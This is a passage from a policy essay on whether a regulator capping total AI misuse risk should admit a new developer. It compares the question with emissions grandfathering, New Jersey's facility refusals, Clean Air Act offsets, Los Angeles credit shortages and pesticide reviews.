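Unlike overuse by boat owners, overuse by AI developers mainly harms other people. Bovens considers a case of this kind, in which farmland is plentiful but farming spoils the countryside for people from a nearby city. He thinks it would be natural to stop new farms and leave the existing ones alone. On this view, E could be refused even though its complaint against D is accurate.

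The analogy is weaker for the earliest period. Bovens supposes that early industry did little harm because the atmosphere could absorb some greenhouse gas without damage, but A's model created a risk of 0.40% a year as soon as it was in use. The regulator created the 1.00% allowance by deciding how much risk to tolerate, and it gave A permission to use some of it. A's claim therefore depends much more on the terms of its permit than on having arrived first.

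Bovens also doesn't think first use gives a permanent right. He discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which every well in a desert runs dry except one. If the well survived by luck, its owner may not charge whatever desperate people will pay. If it survived because its owner looked after it better than the other owners looked after theirs, Nozick suggests high prices might be permissible.

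Bovens concludes from this that an owner can lose a right by seriously wasting a resource or by keeping it when others greatly need it. The two reasons can also combine. In a housing shortage, for example, leaving a house empty for even a short time may be enough for an owner to lose it to squatters.

Bovens's argument would protect A against E but do little for C. Bovens counts dirty production as a kind of waste, and weak safeguards are a close equivalent. If C matched A's risk per user, it could serve its 50 million users with a total risk of 0.05% instead of 0.15%. The other 0.10% is waste in this sense, and it is exactly the amount E needs. A has no such waste and could fairly claim credit for looking after its service well.

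Bovens also considers how much the newcomer loses. Someone who can't get a boat license can go to another lake or take up another hobby. But a poor country without emission rights could lose its means of escaping poverty, so Bovens rejects a permanent division of emission rights based on past use. He supports rights that start unequal and steadily become more equal. E's investors are probably more like the person who can't get a boat license, since they can put their money into something else. A country with no AI developer of its own, or patients who need a service that only E offers, could lose much more.

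Meyer and Sanklecha (2017), in *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, argue that Bovens's defense fails and propose one based on luck instead. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, does not rely on Locke. He argues that past emissions give a country some claim to future emissions because cutting back is painful, but that other reasons may outweigh this claim.

In Knight's example, two equally rich countries emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their total to 10. With equal shares, the first country would have to cut 5 tonnes and the second nothing. Knight would instead give them something like 6 and 4 tonnes, because a sudden halving would probably hurt the first country more than a small cut would hurt the second. A poor country would deserve more than either, since extra emissions would improve its people's lives more.

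For AI, the equivalent cost is the disruption to people who already depend on a service. Suppose one incumbent has to make the missing 0.05 points of room for E, and can do it only by turning users away:

| Incumbent that cuts 0.05 points | Existing users who lose the service (millions) | People E could serve for each user lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 2 |
| B | 33 | 3 |
| C | 17 | 6 |
| D | 25 | 4 |

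If losing a service is three times as bad as never having it, Knight's argument supports refusing E when the alternative is taking room from A, but not when it is taking room from C, because then six people would gain for every one who lost. If C improved its safeguards instead, the only loss would be the money C spent on them.

Knight's argument is also weaker when the high contributor chose to become one. He discusses an objection from Ronald Dworkin, who imagined a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste and then needs more money than others to be equally happy. Compensating Louis seems wrong. Knight replies that many people in rich countries acquired their habits before scientists understood climate change well, or have no practical alternative to driving. C's users may be in a similar position, but the reply is harder to apply to C itself if C already knew about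 the cap when it saved money on safeguards.

### New Jersey's refusals of new facilities

A 2020 New Jersey law requires officials to refuse some new facilities because of the burdens a community already bears. The law and its 2023 rules cover eight kinds of facility, including landfills, scrap metal yards and major sources of air pollution (Antzoulis, 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*).

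The law protects "overburdened" communities. A census block group, a small area used for counting the population, qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

- At least 35% of households have low incomes.
- At least 40% of residents identify as minority or belong to a state-recognized tribal community.
- At least 40% of households have limited English.

When a company applies to open or expand a facility in such an area, or to renew a major air pollution permit there, it prepares a statement on the health and environmental effects, sends it to the municipality and the state's Department of Environmental Protection, and holds a public hearing in the community. The department then decides whether approval would cause or contribute to a combined burden higher than other communities bear. The rules list 26 kinds of burden, called stressors.

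If the answer is yes, the department must refuse a new facility unless it serves a compelling public interest. If an existing facility wants to expand or renew its permit, the department may impose conditions but cannot refuse.

The law therefore creates the last-entrant problem by design. Suppose a community has an old scrapyard with poor pollution controls, and a company wants to open a cleaner one. The department has to refuse the new yard, however much cleaner it is, because it would add to an excessive burden. The old yard may never have to go through the process if it isn't a major source of air pollution and doesn't expand.

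The justification is fairness to residents. Mondaq's *NJ Appellate Division Issues Decision Affirming Historic Environmental Justice Rules* describes the legislature's purpose as preventing additional burdens on these communities. That is a good reason to refuse another scrapyard, but it doesn't explain why the dirtier existing one should have more protection. A likely reason, which Knight gives for emissions, is that closing something people depend on usually costs more than preventing it from opening.

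The exception for a compelling public interest is narrow. Jacobs (2026) reports in *New Jersey EJ Rules Withstand Judicial Review* that the facility must serve that interest in the community where it is located, and that the department doesn't count economic benefits such as local jobs. A major source of air pollution that relies on the exception must also use the most effective controls available. According to Antzoulis, its operator can reject a control because it is technically infeasible, harms the environment disproportionately or involves energy tradeoffs, but not because it is expensive. The same standard applies when an existing major source expands.

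Industry and labor groups challenged the rules in 2023. They objected especially to the definition of "new", which includes a facility that was already operating on 17 April 2023 but lacked a required approval. A recycling industry group argued that a yard that has operated the same way for decades is an existing facility, even if officials later find a gap in its paperwork. The department replied that a company shouldn't get the benefits of an existing permit if it never had one.

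A state appeals court unanimously upheld the rules on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *NJ Environmental Justice Rules Survive Industry Challenge* (2026) reported. The court accepted the definition of "new" and the exclusion of economic benefits. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July to review four parts of the rules, including that definition and the standard for pollution controls. One challenger has also asked it to reconsider how far courts should defer to an agency's reading of a law. The rules remain in force during the appeal.

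The appeals court judged whether the rules are lawful, so its decision is not evidence of how often the department refuses new facilities or whether pollution has fallen.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea that an incumbent keeps its priority only if it has complied with the rules. If C had hidden part of its risk to get its permit, the regulator could treat it as a new applicant and compare it directly with E. New Jersey's main reason for refusing newcomers is harder to apply to AI. Its law corrects an unequal burden between communities, and a refused company may still be able to build somewhere less polluted. A worldwide cap on AI risk protects everyone against the total, so refusing E doesn't correct an inequality between groups of victims, and E has nowhere else to apply.

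### When the incumbents are also the richest

Bovens suggests that after people have overused a resource, society might ask for larger sacrifices from those who can most easily bear them. This counts against the incumbents in AI if they have the most money and computers. A would dislike spending more on safeguards, but E might not survive a refusal. A's reliance on its permit is then a weaker reason to make E bear the whole burden.

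Refusal could also make the incumbents richer. After the regulator turns E away, the remaining 0.05% would let A add 50 million users, but 100 million people wanted E's service. Because the permitted companies couldn't meet all the demand, they could raise their prices. An extra dollar a year from each of their 700 million users would bring in $700 million, without any improvement in their models. They would also gain another year of experience and records of attempted misuse that E would lack, so E's estimates might still be less certain than theirs the next time it applied.

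Entrenchment isn't always unfair. A may have earned its position, like the well owner in Nozick's example who kept the water flowing through hard work. Its users might have chosen it for its good safeguards, and it is one of the two safest developers per user. C, by contrast, was lucky in its timing, and the regulator would be protecting it from a competitor that does the same job with a third of the risk per user.

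E may also have safeguards that the incumbents lack. If C copied them and cut its own contribution to 0.05%, all five developers could operate at a total risk of 0.95%, no more than today. But E could publish or license its safeguards without releasing a model. This benefit is therefore a reason to admit E only if the safeguards have to be proven in real use, or if C wouldn't adopt them unless it were losing customers to a competitor.

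E's model might also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use them. If it prevented 0.06 points of risk a year from other developers' models, admitting E would raise the total by only 0.04, and it would fit under the cap. The regulator wouldn't have to make an exception for E, because the total would already include this benefit. Benefits of a different kind, such as new medicines, can't offset the risk of a cyberattack in this way. A public-interest exception could take them into account, but the public would then bear more risk than the cap allows, and E would have an incentive to promise medicines to get the exception.

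### When refusal is defensible

A regulator can defend refusing a newcomer if all of the following are true:

- The refusal would lower the total risk, after allowing for attackers and users who go elsewhere.
- The incumbents have to meet safety standards at least as strict as the newcomer's, so that they aren't filling the cap with risk they could reasonably avoid.
- The regulator published the rule and the remaining headroom before the newcomer made its main investment, and didn't reward anyone for rushing.
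- The newcomer offers no public benefit large enough to justify the added risk to people who may never use its service.
- The refusal expires, or the newcomer has a realistic way to get in later.

The regulator also has to apply the same caution to everyone's estimates. If it refuses E because the true total might be over the cap, that doubt is also a reason to ask the incumbents for reductions.

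In the example, refusing E fails the second condition as long as C keeps its whole 0.15%. But the public didn't cause that unfairness, and admitting E immediately would correct it by exposing them to a total risk of 1.05%. It would be better to keep E out for a short time while the regulator requires C to improve. A wait of a few months might be reasonable. If C kept its permit unchanged for years, the regulator could not give E a good reason for the refusal.

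A refusal would be much easier to justify if careful developers had filled the cap. Suppose ten companies each contribute 0.10% and serve 100 million people, and an eleventh company just like them applies. None of the ten is wasteful like C, so there is no waste to cut to make room, and admitting the eleventh would take the total to 1.10%. The eleventh company could still complain that it was unlucky to arrive last. But to admit it, the regulator would have to either take an equally safe service away from people who already depend on it or expose the public to more risk than it promised, and either would be harder to defend than the refusal.

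## Requiring the newcomer to offset its contribution

A newcomer that doesn't fit under a cap can offset its contribution by paying someone else to cut theirs. American law requires new factories to do this in *nonattainment areas*, where the air is already dirtier than the national standards allow. A regulator that simply enforced the standards there would have to refuse every large new plant.

### Strict controls first, then a larger cut elsewhere

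Under the Clean Air Act, as reproduced on the legal website OpenJurist, a company that wants to build a large plant in a nonattainment area must first meet the "lowest achievable emission rate". This is the strictest limit that any state has set for that kind of plant, or that any such plant achieves in practice, according to the definition published by GPO, the government's publishing office. An owner can avoid a state's limit by showing that it isn't achievable, but the definition doesn't mention cost, which regulators do consider in clean areas.

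The company must then offset the emissions that remain. Under 42 U.S.C. § 7503, it must have obtained enough reductions by the time the plant is due to start operating.

For most pollutants, the reduction must at least equal the new emissions. For ozone it must be larger, and the required ratio of reductions to new emissions rises with the severity of the pollution. eCFR's *Review of New Sources and Modifications* gives the ratios for volatile organic compounds, which help to form ozone. The last two columns of the table apply the same ratios to E, which is 0.05% short of the room it needs in the five-developer example.

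| Ozone pollution in the area | Tons cut per new ton | Size of a "large" plant (tons a year) | Cut E would need (%) | Total with E (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 1.1 | 100 | 0.055 | 0.995 |
| Moderate | 1.15 | 100 | 0.0575 | 0.9925 |
| Serious | 1.2 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Severe | 1.3 | 25 | 0.065 | 0.985 |
| Extreme | 1.5 | 10 | 0.075 | 0.975 |

The size at which a plant counts as large also falls as the air gets worse. An AI regulator could similarly assess smaller developers as the total risk approached the cap.

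In severe and extreme areas, a state may lower the ratio to 1.2, which reduces the offsets newcomers need, if it makes every existing large source use the best available control technology for these compounds.

### Buying a cut from C

At a ratio of 1.2 to 1, E has to buy a reduction of 0.06 percentage points. If C sells it, C's contribution falls from 0.15% to 0.09% and the incumbents' total falls to 0.89%. Adding E's contribution brings the total to 0.99%, just under the cap.

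C could make the reduction by improving its safeguards until its risk per 100 million users fell from 0.30% to 0.18%. The five developers would then serve 800 million people in total. If C turned away 20 million users instead, the five would serve 780 million, which is still 80 million more than the incumbents serve without E.

This purchase works only if the 0.05% of headroom exists, and the assessors' estimates are too rough to establish that. Under a stricter rule, closer to the American one, E would have to offset its whole contribution regardless of the headroom. It would need to buy a cut of 0.12 points, and the total would fall to 0.93%. C could supply 0.10 points of the cut by matching A's safeguards, and D could supply the rest.

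The stricter rule works even if nobody knows the total, because the regulator only has to know how E's contribution compares with the cut it buys. Suppose every developer's true contribution is twice the estimate. The incumbents' true total is then 1.90%, and E adds 0.20 points. If E buys a cut that assessors estimate at 0.06 points, the true total rises to 1.98%. If it buys a cut that they estimate at 0.12 points, the true total falls to 1.86%.

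A full offset keeps the newcomer from adding to the total risk, though it can't bring the total back under a cap that the incumbents have already exceeded. Many regulators might settle for a full offset while the risk estimates remain poor.

### Which reductions count

In the air-quality district around Los Angeles, a company can sell an emissions reduction as a credit only if the reduction is real, quantifiable, enforceable, permanent and surplus to what the law already requires (Aviation and Airport Development Law, *The National Resources Defense Council Challenge to the Southern California Air Quality*, 2011). A factory that installs a filter to comply with a new rule therefore can't sell the resulting reduction.

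The federal rules in the eCFR deal with several ways a company could meet these tests only on paper. One is to sell room it never used. Suppose D has a permit for 0.16% but contributes 0.10%, and the regulator's total of 0.95% counts D's actual contribution. If D sells its spare 0.06 to E, D's risk doesn't change and the total rises to 1.05%. The rules prevent this by measuring a plant's reduction against its actual emissions if the area's pollution plan is also based on actual emissions.

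The rules also forbid a company from claiming credit for a reduction that the authorities have already relied on to grant another permit or to show that the area will meet its standards.

A plant that promises to switch to a cleaner fuel earns credit only if its permit requires an equally effective measure should it ever switch back. C's permit would need a similar condition. If attackers learned to defeat C's new safeguards, C would have to find others or turn users away to stay at 0.09%.

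Offsets normally have to reduce the same pollutant that the newcomer emits, although regulators may allow exchanges between fine particles and the chemicals that form them, at an approved ratio. Under a similar rule for AI, E couldn't offset a higher risk of cyberattacks by paying for a lower risk of epidemics. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack gain little from protection against a virus.

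Whether a reduction is surplus matters less when the seller is itself under the cap. Suppose C had planned to improve its safeguards anyway. Then E has paid for nothing new, and the public is worse off because the total would otherwise have fallen to 0.89%. But the total is still only 0.99%, because C's permit now limits C to 0.09%.

The problem is much worse if the seller is outside the cap. If E pays a foreign developer that isn't in the ledger for a cut that developer was going to make anyway, the five developers' total is 1.05% and the payment hasn't reduced any risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes open-ended pollution credit programs like this, which give each company a baseline but don't cap the total. In theory, they can create unlimited credits while total emissions rise.

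### When Los Angeles ran short of credits

The South Coast Air Quality Management District covers Los Angeles and three neighboring counties. In *Offset Shortage and Permit Moratorium in SCAQMD* (2009), Nazemi, a senior district official, described its air as the worst in the country for ozone and fine particles. According to his slides, an offset credit to emit one pound of PM10 a day cost an average of $3,859 in 2000. By early 2009 the price was $258,250, about 67 times as much, and the supply of credits had fallen by 52%.

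Many applicants never had to pay these prices because the district kept its own bank of credits to cover small businesses, equipment replacements and essential services such as hospitals and police stations. In 2007 it voted to let power companies pay about half the market price for credits it had set aside for public projects (Los Angeles Times, 2008).

Environmental groups sued. In 2008 a judge struck down the rules for tracking the bank and for giving power plants access to it, and ordered a new environmental assessment before the district could use the rules. The district suspended the bank. According to *AQMD's Permit Moratorium Fact Sheet* (South Coast AQMD, 2009), a gas station would then need about $255,000 of credits, a hospital boiler $2 million and a landfill energy project $140 million.

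By July 2009 the suspension was holding up more than 1,400 permits, and Nazemi counted only about a dozen projects that had bought credits on the market. In *SB 696 Provides a Clear Path to Lift Permit Moratorium*, Wallerstein (2009) put the lost investment at more than $5 billion. He ran the district and was campaigning for a bill to end the moratorium, so he had a reason to choose a high figure.

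The court ruling caused the moratorium, but the shortage of credits made it much harder for applicants to get around it. Credit prices had already risen about 22-fold by 2007, the year before the ruling. When the bank closed, applicants could in theory buy credits elsewhere, but few did. An offset rule can therefore exclude newcomers, particularly small ones, almost as effectively as a refusal.

The state legislature responded to the ruling in September 2009 by passing *California Senate Bill SB827*, which the governor approved the next month. The bill let the district issue permits to essential services and to exempt businesses until May 2012, despite the ruling. It also required the district to use credits from reductions and shutdowns at small sources since 1990. Senator Alan Lowenthal, who opposed the bill, called it "a direct assault" on California's environmental review law, according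 to Capitol Weekly's *Turmoil, anger at 11th hour as LA smog-credits bill neared victory*.

The district had decided not to revive its own rule giving power plants access to the bank, but a second law required it to transfer credits for PM10 and sulfur oxides to eligible plants. One of them, the Sentinel project, bought its credits for the other pollutants on the open market, according to *Revision to South Coast Portion of California State Implementation Plan*.

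The district formally repealed the disputed rules in January 2010, as Wallerstein's *Repeal of Rule 1315 and Rule 1309.1* (2010) had recommended. It adopted a new tracking rule a year later, and the judge then revoked her order (Citadel Environmental, 2011). EPA (2012) approved the new rule. The rule, South Coast AQMD's *Rule 1315. Federal New Source Review Tracking System* (2011), is meant to let the district keep issuing permits from its bank through 2030, and it counts some reductions the district hadn't previously tracked.

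Those reductions may have been real, since a workshop that closes stops polluting whether or not anyone issues a certificate. But when the legislature told the district to use such credits, more than a thousand permits were waiting, which made it hard to judge the credits neutrally. The same doubt applies to the recounts in Indiana and Wyoming.

The district's accounts suggest how uncertain a stock of credits can be. A chart in Nazemi's slides covers 388 tons a day, for all pollutants, up to 2006. The district had used 77 tons for permits and still held 118. It had removed or discounted the other 193, about half of the total, including 124 tons from before 1990 that it gave up under an agreement with EPA. The chart doesn't show what was wrong with them, so it isn't evidence that half the reductions were false. But anyone relying on the original balance would have expected about twice as much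 as remained usable.

Environmental groups argued that the district was issuing credits that failed the five tests. The federal appeals court for the region rejected their challenge in 2011, after first considering which court had jurisdiction. In a later case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2015) found that EPA hadn't validated the banked reductions when it approved the tracking rule, and wasn't required to. Opponents could still challenge the offsets for a particular plant when that plant got its permit.

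An AI regulator would have fewer sellers of offsets and weaker evidence that the offsets worked. Los Angeles has thousands of pollution sources, while the example has only four incumbents. An inspector can check that a boiler is gone, but nobody can see directly whether a cyberattack has become less likely.

### The nearest proposals for AI

No published proposal appears to require a new AI developer to pay for a reduction in another developer's risk. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026) comes closest. It proposes that a regulator cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits to use it. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing.

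Suppose C needs three permits for each unit of computing and E needs one. If C gives up 10 units and sells the 30 permits to E, E can use 30 units. This rewards good safeguards, and E can buy from any permit holder, not just C. But the cap applies to training, so once a model exists, its developer could increase the risk by adding millions of users without buying another permit.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes an annual cap on the computing that companies use to run AI products for consumers. The cap is meant to make AI more efficient and accessible, not to limit a shared harm. Small companies could earn money by selling allowances they didn't need, so a newcomer might be a seller instead of a buyer.

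In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government for compulsory cover against catastrophes, with fees that depend on their estimated risk. The fees would help fund safety research, and projects that attracted contributions from developers would receive extra public money. This plan would give E a reason to reduce its risk, but E could pay its fee and start operating with the total risk at 1.05%, whereas an offset would require a reduction in risk before E started.

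### Paying for better safeguards

E could pay C to make its model harder to misuse. Suppose C's 0.15% risk comes from 15 serious attempts a year, of which 10% get past the safeguards, and 0.1% of those lead to a major attack. To sell E a reduction of 0.06 percentage points, C has to lower the share of attempts that get past the safeguards from 10% to 6%.

Testers could measure that change better than they could measure the risk itself. They would need about 700 independent attempts before the improvement and 700 after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would be harder to make the attempts resemble those of real criminals, who may spend months on a method that the testers never consider.

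Someone would also have to certify that C's improvement was good enough for E to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. A regulator would therefore probably have to create a body to do the certifying.

Even a real improvement at C may lower the total by less than the risk it removes at C, because blocked attackers can try another model. If half of that risk reappears at D, the total falls by only 0.03 percentage points, and E then brings it to 1.02%. The extra 20% that E has to buy is enough only if no more than a sixth of the risk moves elsewhere. In general, a ratio of *r* to 1 covers a loss of up to 1 − 1/*r* of the reduction, which is a third at the highest ozone ratio, 1.5.

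The regulator should set the ratio after studying how easily attackers can switch between models. If C's model is the only one that helps with a certain kind of attack, a low ratio may be enough. If several equally weak models are available, even a ratio of 1.5 may be far too low, and E would do better to buy improvements at all of them.

### Paying to retire a model

C could instead retire an old model that accounts for 0.06 points of its contribution. An inspector could easily confirm that the service was off, provided C had never published the weights. But if the old model's users and attackers all move to C's newer model, C's contribution may hardly change. The regulator would therefore have to lower C's total permit, not just remove the old model from the ledger.

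C may also have planned to retire the model soon because it was expensive to run. Air regulators similarly have to decide whether a factory's closure counts as an offset. Under the rules in the eCFR, they may generally credit a shutdown that happened after the base year of the area's pollution plan, or an older one if the new plant replaces it. An owner whose shutdown might come too early to count has a reason to keep an old plant running until a buyer for the credit appears.

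A strict date also reduces the supply of credits. In 1996, EPA proposed easing the restrictions on credits from shutdowns so that more offsets would be available in polluted areas. An AI regulator would have to make the same choice. If it credits old retirements, E may enter because of a reduction that happened long ago. If it credits only new ones, C has a reason to keep a risky model online for another year in the hope of selling the credit for retiring it.

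### Paying for defences that everyone shares

E could also pay to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software, which would make attacks less likely to succeed whichever model the attacker used. If the five developers would together contribute a risk of 1.05% without these repairs, stopping about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded would reduce the total to 1.00%. Stopping about 6% would reduce it to 0.99%, the same total as if E bought the cut from C.

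Shared defences avoid some of the worst problems of buying from an incumbent. C gets no reward for its weak safeguards and can't block the deal. Attackers who switch models still face the better defences.

The reduction is much harder to measure, though. Software companies and governments repair weaknesses all the time, so an assessor would have to estimate how many attacks E's money prevented beyond those that these repairs would have stopped anyway. Major attacks are too rare for anyone to detect a 5% drop. Defences also become less effective as attackers find new weaknesses, so E might have to pay every year to keep its place under the cap.

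The regulator would also have to lower the incumbents' limits as soon as it credited E with the improvement. Otherwise the incumbents could use the same reduction to grow. If better defences cut every contribution by 5%, A's would fall from 0.40% to 0.38%, and A could add about 20 million users before reaching its old limit again. If all four incumbents did this, the total with E would be about 1.045%.

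Better defences could also encourage developers to take more risks with their models, because the consequences would seem less serious. This would undo some of the benefit even if the defences worked as intended.

Defences may therefore work better as an extra condition of entry than as the whole offset. The regulator could require E to pay for them but give it no credit until there was good evidence that the total risk had fallen. An improvement at C that testers can check before E starts is a better basis for a permit.

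### Sellers who refuse and sellers who profit

Assume again that each user brings in $10 of profit a year. If the incumbents can make a cut of 0.06 only by turning users away, C loses the least:

| Seller | Users turned away (millions) | Profit lost ($ million a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 600 |
| B | 40 | 400 |
| C | 20 | 200 |
| D | 30 | 300 |

E would earn $1 billion a year from its 100 million users, so it can afford any of these prices. It would probably buy from C, which could charge almost $300 million and still be cheaper than D. If C could make the same cut by spending $50 million on safeguards, it would profit by up to $250 million.

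A seller may still refuse, because a sale lets in a competitor. Suppose competition from E would force A to lower its prices by a dollar a user. A would lose $400 million a year, so it could offer C a large sum not to sell. If E were a start-up with low profits, A could easily outbid it, as in the auction.

The regulator could avoid this problem by buying the reductions itself. It could invite sealed offers from the incumbents, accept the cheapest that passed the tests, and charge E. C wouldn't know which newcomer it was helping, and A couldn't easily pay everyone to refuse. With only four possible sellers, the regulator might still need the power to make an incumbent sell at the cost of the improvement plus a reasonable profit.

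Paying C also rewards it for ending a shortage that its own carelessness helped to create. If C had used safeguards as good as A's from the start, the incumbents' total risk would have been 0.85% and E would have needed no offset. A, which was careful, has no comparably cheap risk reduction to sell. Other developers might learn to delay their own safety improvements until somebody offers to pay for them.

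A stricter test for surplus would remove most of this reward. Suppose the regulator expects every incumbent to stay at or below 0.20% per 100 million users and pays only for cuts below that rate. C then has to cut its contribution from 0.15% to 0.10% at its own expense. The incumbents' total falls to 0.90%, and E's contribution brings it exactly to the cap, so E doesn't have to buy anything. E would need to pay someone only if the regulator wanted a margin below the cap or another newcomer had arrived first.

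### When competitors trade permission to operate

Any deal between E and C is also a deal between competitors. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that, under American antitrust law, courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

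Felstead doesn't discuss offsets, but he applies these rules to a similar case, in which AI companies agree to pause development when a model fails a safety test. He sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a direct agreement as an illegal restriction of output. An independent auditor with objective tests might help the companies argue for the more lenient standard. Pausing because a law required it wouldn't violate antitrust law.

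An offset could fall on either side of this line. If E pays C to turn away 20 million users, the deal looks a lot like paying a competitor to reduce its output. If E pays C to improve its safeguards and C keeps all its users, total output rises because E can enter, so the companies have a better defence. A payment from A to C to keep E out would be the hardest to defend.

A law that required E to obtain an offset might not protect every term of the deal. E would have to find a reduction, but C could still refuse to sell one, and the two companies could use the negotiation to divide customers or agree on prices. E would also want to see C's records of misuse before paying, and those records could reveal a lot about C's business.

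Buying through the regulator would reduce these risks, because the companies wouldn't negotiate with each other or see each other's records. The legislature could also state in the law which trades it permits. A promise from one enforcement agency would give less protection, because the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all bring antitrust cases, as Felstead notes. A cap that covered developers in several countries would need similar permission in each country.

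## Reducing or ending the incumbents' priority

An offset makes the newcomer pay for room that the incumbents already hold. A regulator can instead limit how long the incumbents hold it, so that E eventually competes with A, B, C and D on equal terms. This may also lower the total risk, because a company that can keep an old product under looser rules has less reason to replace it.

### Why owners keep old sources running

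Suppose C has an old model that contributes 0.15% a year, and plans to replace it after one year with a model that contributes 0.08%. The regulator then requires expensive safeguards on every new model but exempts models already in use. The safeguards would cut the replacement's contribution to 0.05%, but C may keep its old model longer to avoid paying for them.

| What C does | Year 1 (%) | Year 2 (%) | Year 3 (%) | Sum (%) |
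| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces the model, with no new rule | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Replaces it on time under the rule | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Keeps it to avoid the rule | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

If C keeps the old model, the safety rule has raised its contribution over the three years by 45%.

Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who wrote about car emission standards in 1982. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable* explains that when standards make new cars more expensive, people keep their dirtier old ones longer. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, by the economist Robert Stavins (2005), discusses the wider class of rules that are stricter for newer sources. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation*, he argues that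 these rules slow replacement and cost more in the long run than uniform rules would. Under some conditions, they also lead to higher emissions.

The evidence from cars suggests that such a rule can do a lot of good and still miss a chance to cut pollution from old cars. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues used half a century of data on American cars and several research designs. They found that pollution per mile from new cars has fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967, and that the standards probably caused most of the decline. But the standards do nothing to encourage owners to scrap old cars, which is one reason Jacobsen and colleagues don't consider them cost-effective. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, the pollution from an older car often costs society more than the car is worth.

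Santiago, the capital of Chile, took the opposite approach in 1992. It heavily restricted the use of older, polluting cars and left newer, cleaner ones alone.

The evidence on power plants is more disputed. American clean-air law required new coal plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing ones. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) explains that owners may respond by keeping old plants open longer or running them harder, which could raise pollution in the short run if the effect is large. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call this exemption the tragic flaw of the 1970 Clean Air Act, according to *Struggling for Context*, Oren's (2016) reply to their book.

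Other lawyers disagreed with Revesz at an event Harvey covered for the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. One of them, William Bumpers, estimated that 100 gigawatts of coal power would retire by 2025. Either new rules for existing plants or cheap natural gas could explain these retirements. Cheap gas would have closed many old plants with or without an exemption, so it is hard to tell from the closures alone how much longer the exemption had kept old plants running.

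An exemption can also discourage upgrades if the owner loses it by rebuilding the plant. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) concluded that the Bush administration's policy on such changes encouraged some worthwhile modernization but discouraged some that would otherwise have happened. In their view, exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and can't be justified as fair.

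AI developers probably have less reason to keep old models running than power companies have to keep old plants running. Electricity from an old plant is as useful as electricity from a new one, but an old model gives worse answers, and its users may leave for a competitor. Developers are more likely to hold on to cheap older models used inside other companies' products, where customers may not know or care which model they are using.

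### The case for temporary protection

Congress had sensible reasons for exempting existing plants from its new permit requirements in 1977. Hsu (2006) describes the argument that sudden changes would upset owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that companies could install pollution controls more cheaply while building a plant than afterward. The last reason applies only partly to AI. A developer can add a filter for dangerous requests to a running service, although retraining the model would cost more.

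But Huber (2019) blames overly generous protection of this kind for some of the worst mistakes in environmental policy. In extreme cases, he writes, pollution may end up higher than if the government had left its policy unchanged.

Exemptions are also hard to remove later. In October 1998 two senators introduced bills to make old power plants meet the standards for new ones. One would have given the plants ten years to comply. Congress enacted neither, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, an article in the Yale Law Journal. Incumbents have good reason to defend rules that keep competitors out, so a regulator that wants their priority to end should put the end date in the first permit.

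### Reviewing old pesticides as a group

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 reopened old pesticide permissions in the United States. It required EPA to review every existing *tolerance*, the maximum residue of a pesticide that may legally remain on a food, and to consider the combined effects of chemicals that harm the body in the same way, instead of judging each one alone. EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) gives the deadline for this review as 3 August 2006, about ten years after the law passed.

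The organophosphates were the first group that EPA identified, in 1999. The OECD says they all block an enzyme that the nervous system needs. According to EPA's *Assessing Cumulative Risk*, the whole group has to meet the standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". An old pesticide could therefore lose some of its uses because of exposure to other pesticides in the group, even if its own residues had been acceptable for decades.

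The law required EPA to start with the pesticides that appeared to pose the greatest risk. EPA published a preliminary assessment of the group in December 2001, a revised one in June 2002 and an update in August 2006, according to its *Common Mechanism Groups; Cumulative Exposure and Risk Assessment*.

EPA made cuts before it had the final total. When it announced the revised assessment, it said that over the previous several years it had lowered the amounts farmers could apply and cancelled some uses completely. It said these cuts had substantially reduced the risk and helped the group achieve the high level of safety found in the assessment. EPA described the cuts as its own regulatory actions, but that doesn't show how much the manufacturers influenced which uses were cancelled.

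The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose 0.06 points of C's risk come from a tool that lets 2 million people automate security tests, and the other 0.09 come from its 48 million ordinary users. C could free up the 0.05 points that E needs by closing the tool, or by turning away about 27 million ordinary users. If the tool is very profitable, C will prefer to lose the ordinary users. A regulator that wanted to disrupt as few people as possible would close the tool.

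The dispute continued after the 2006 assessment. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, later petitioned EPA to revoke the tolerances for all the remaining organophosphates by 1 October 2022, the deadline for another review. It also wanted EPA to base its limits on a measure that would protect children from learning disabilities. Whether the organophosphates' total risk looks acceptable can depend on which harm is measured.

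The pesticide law avoids the worst unfairness of a first-come, first-served rule, because an old use has to pass the same combined test as a new one. But the review took ten years, and many old uses continued in the meantime. An AI regulator would need to finish a similar review in months.

### Ten years of priority for satellites

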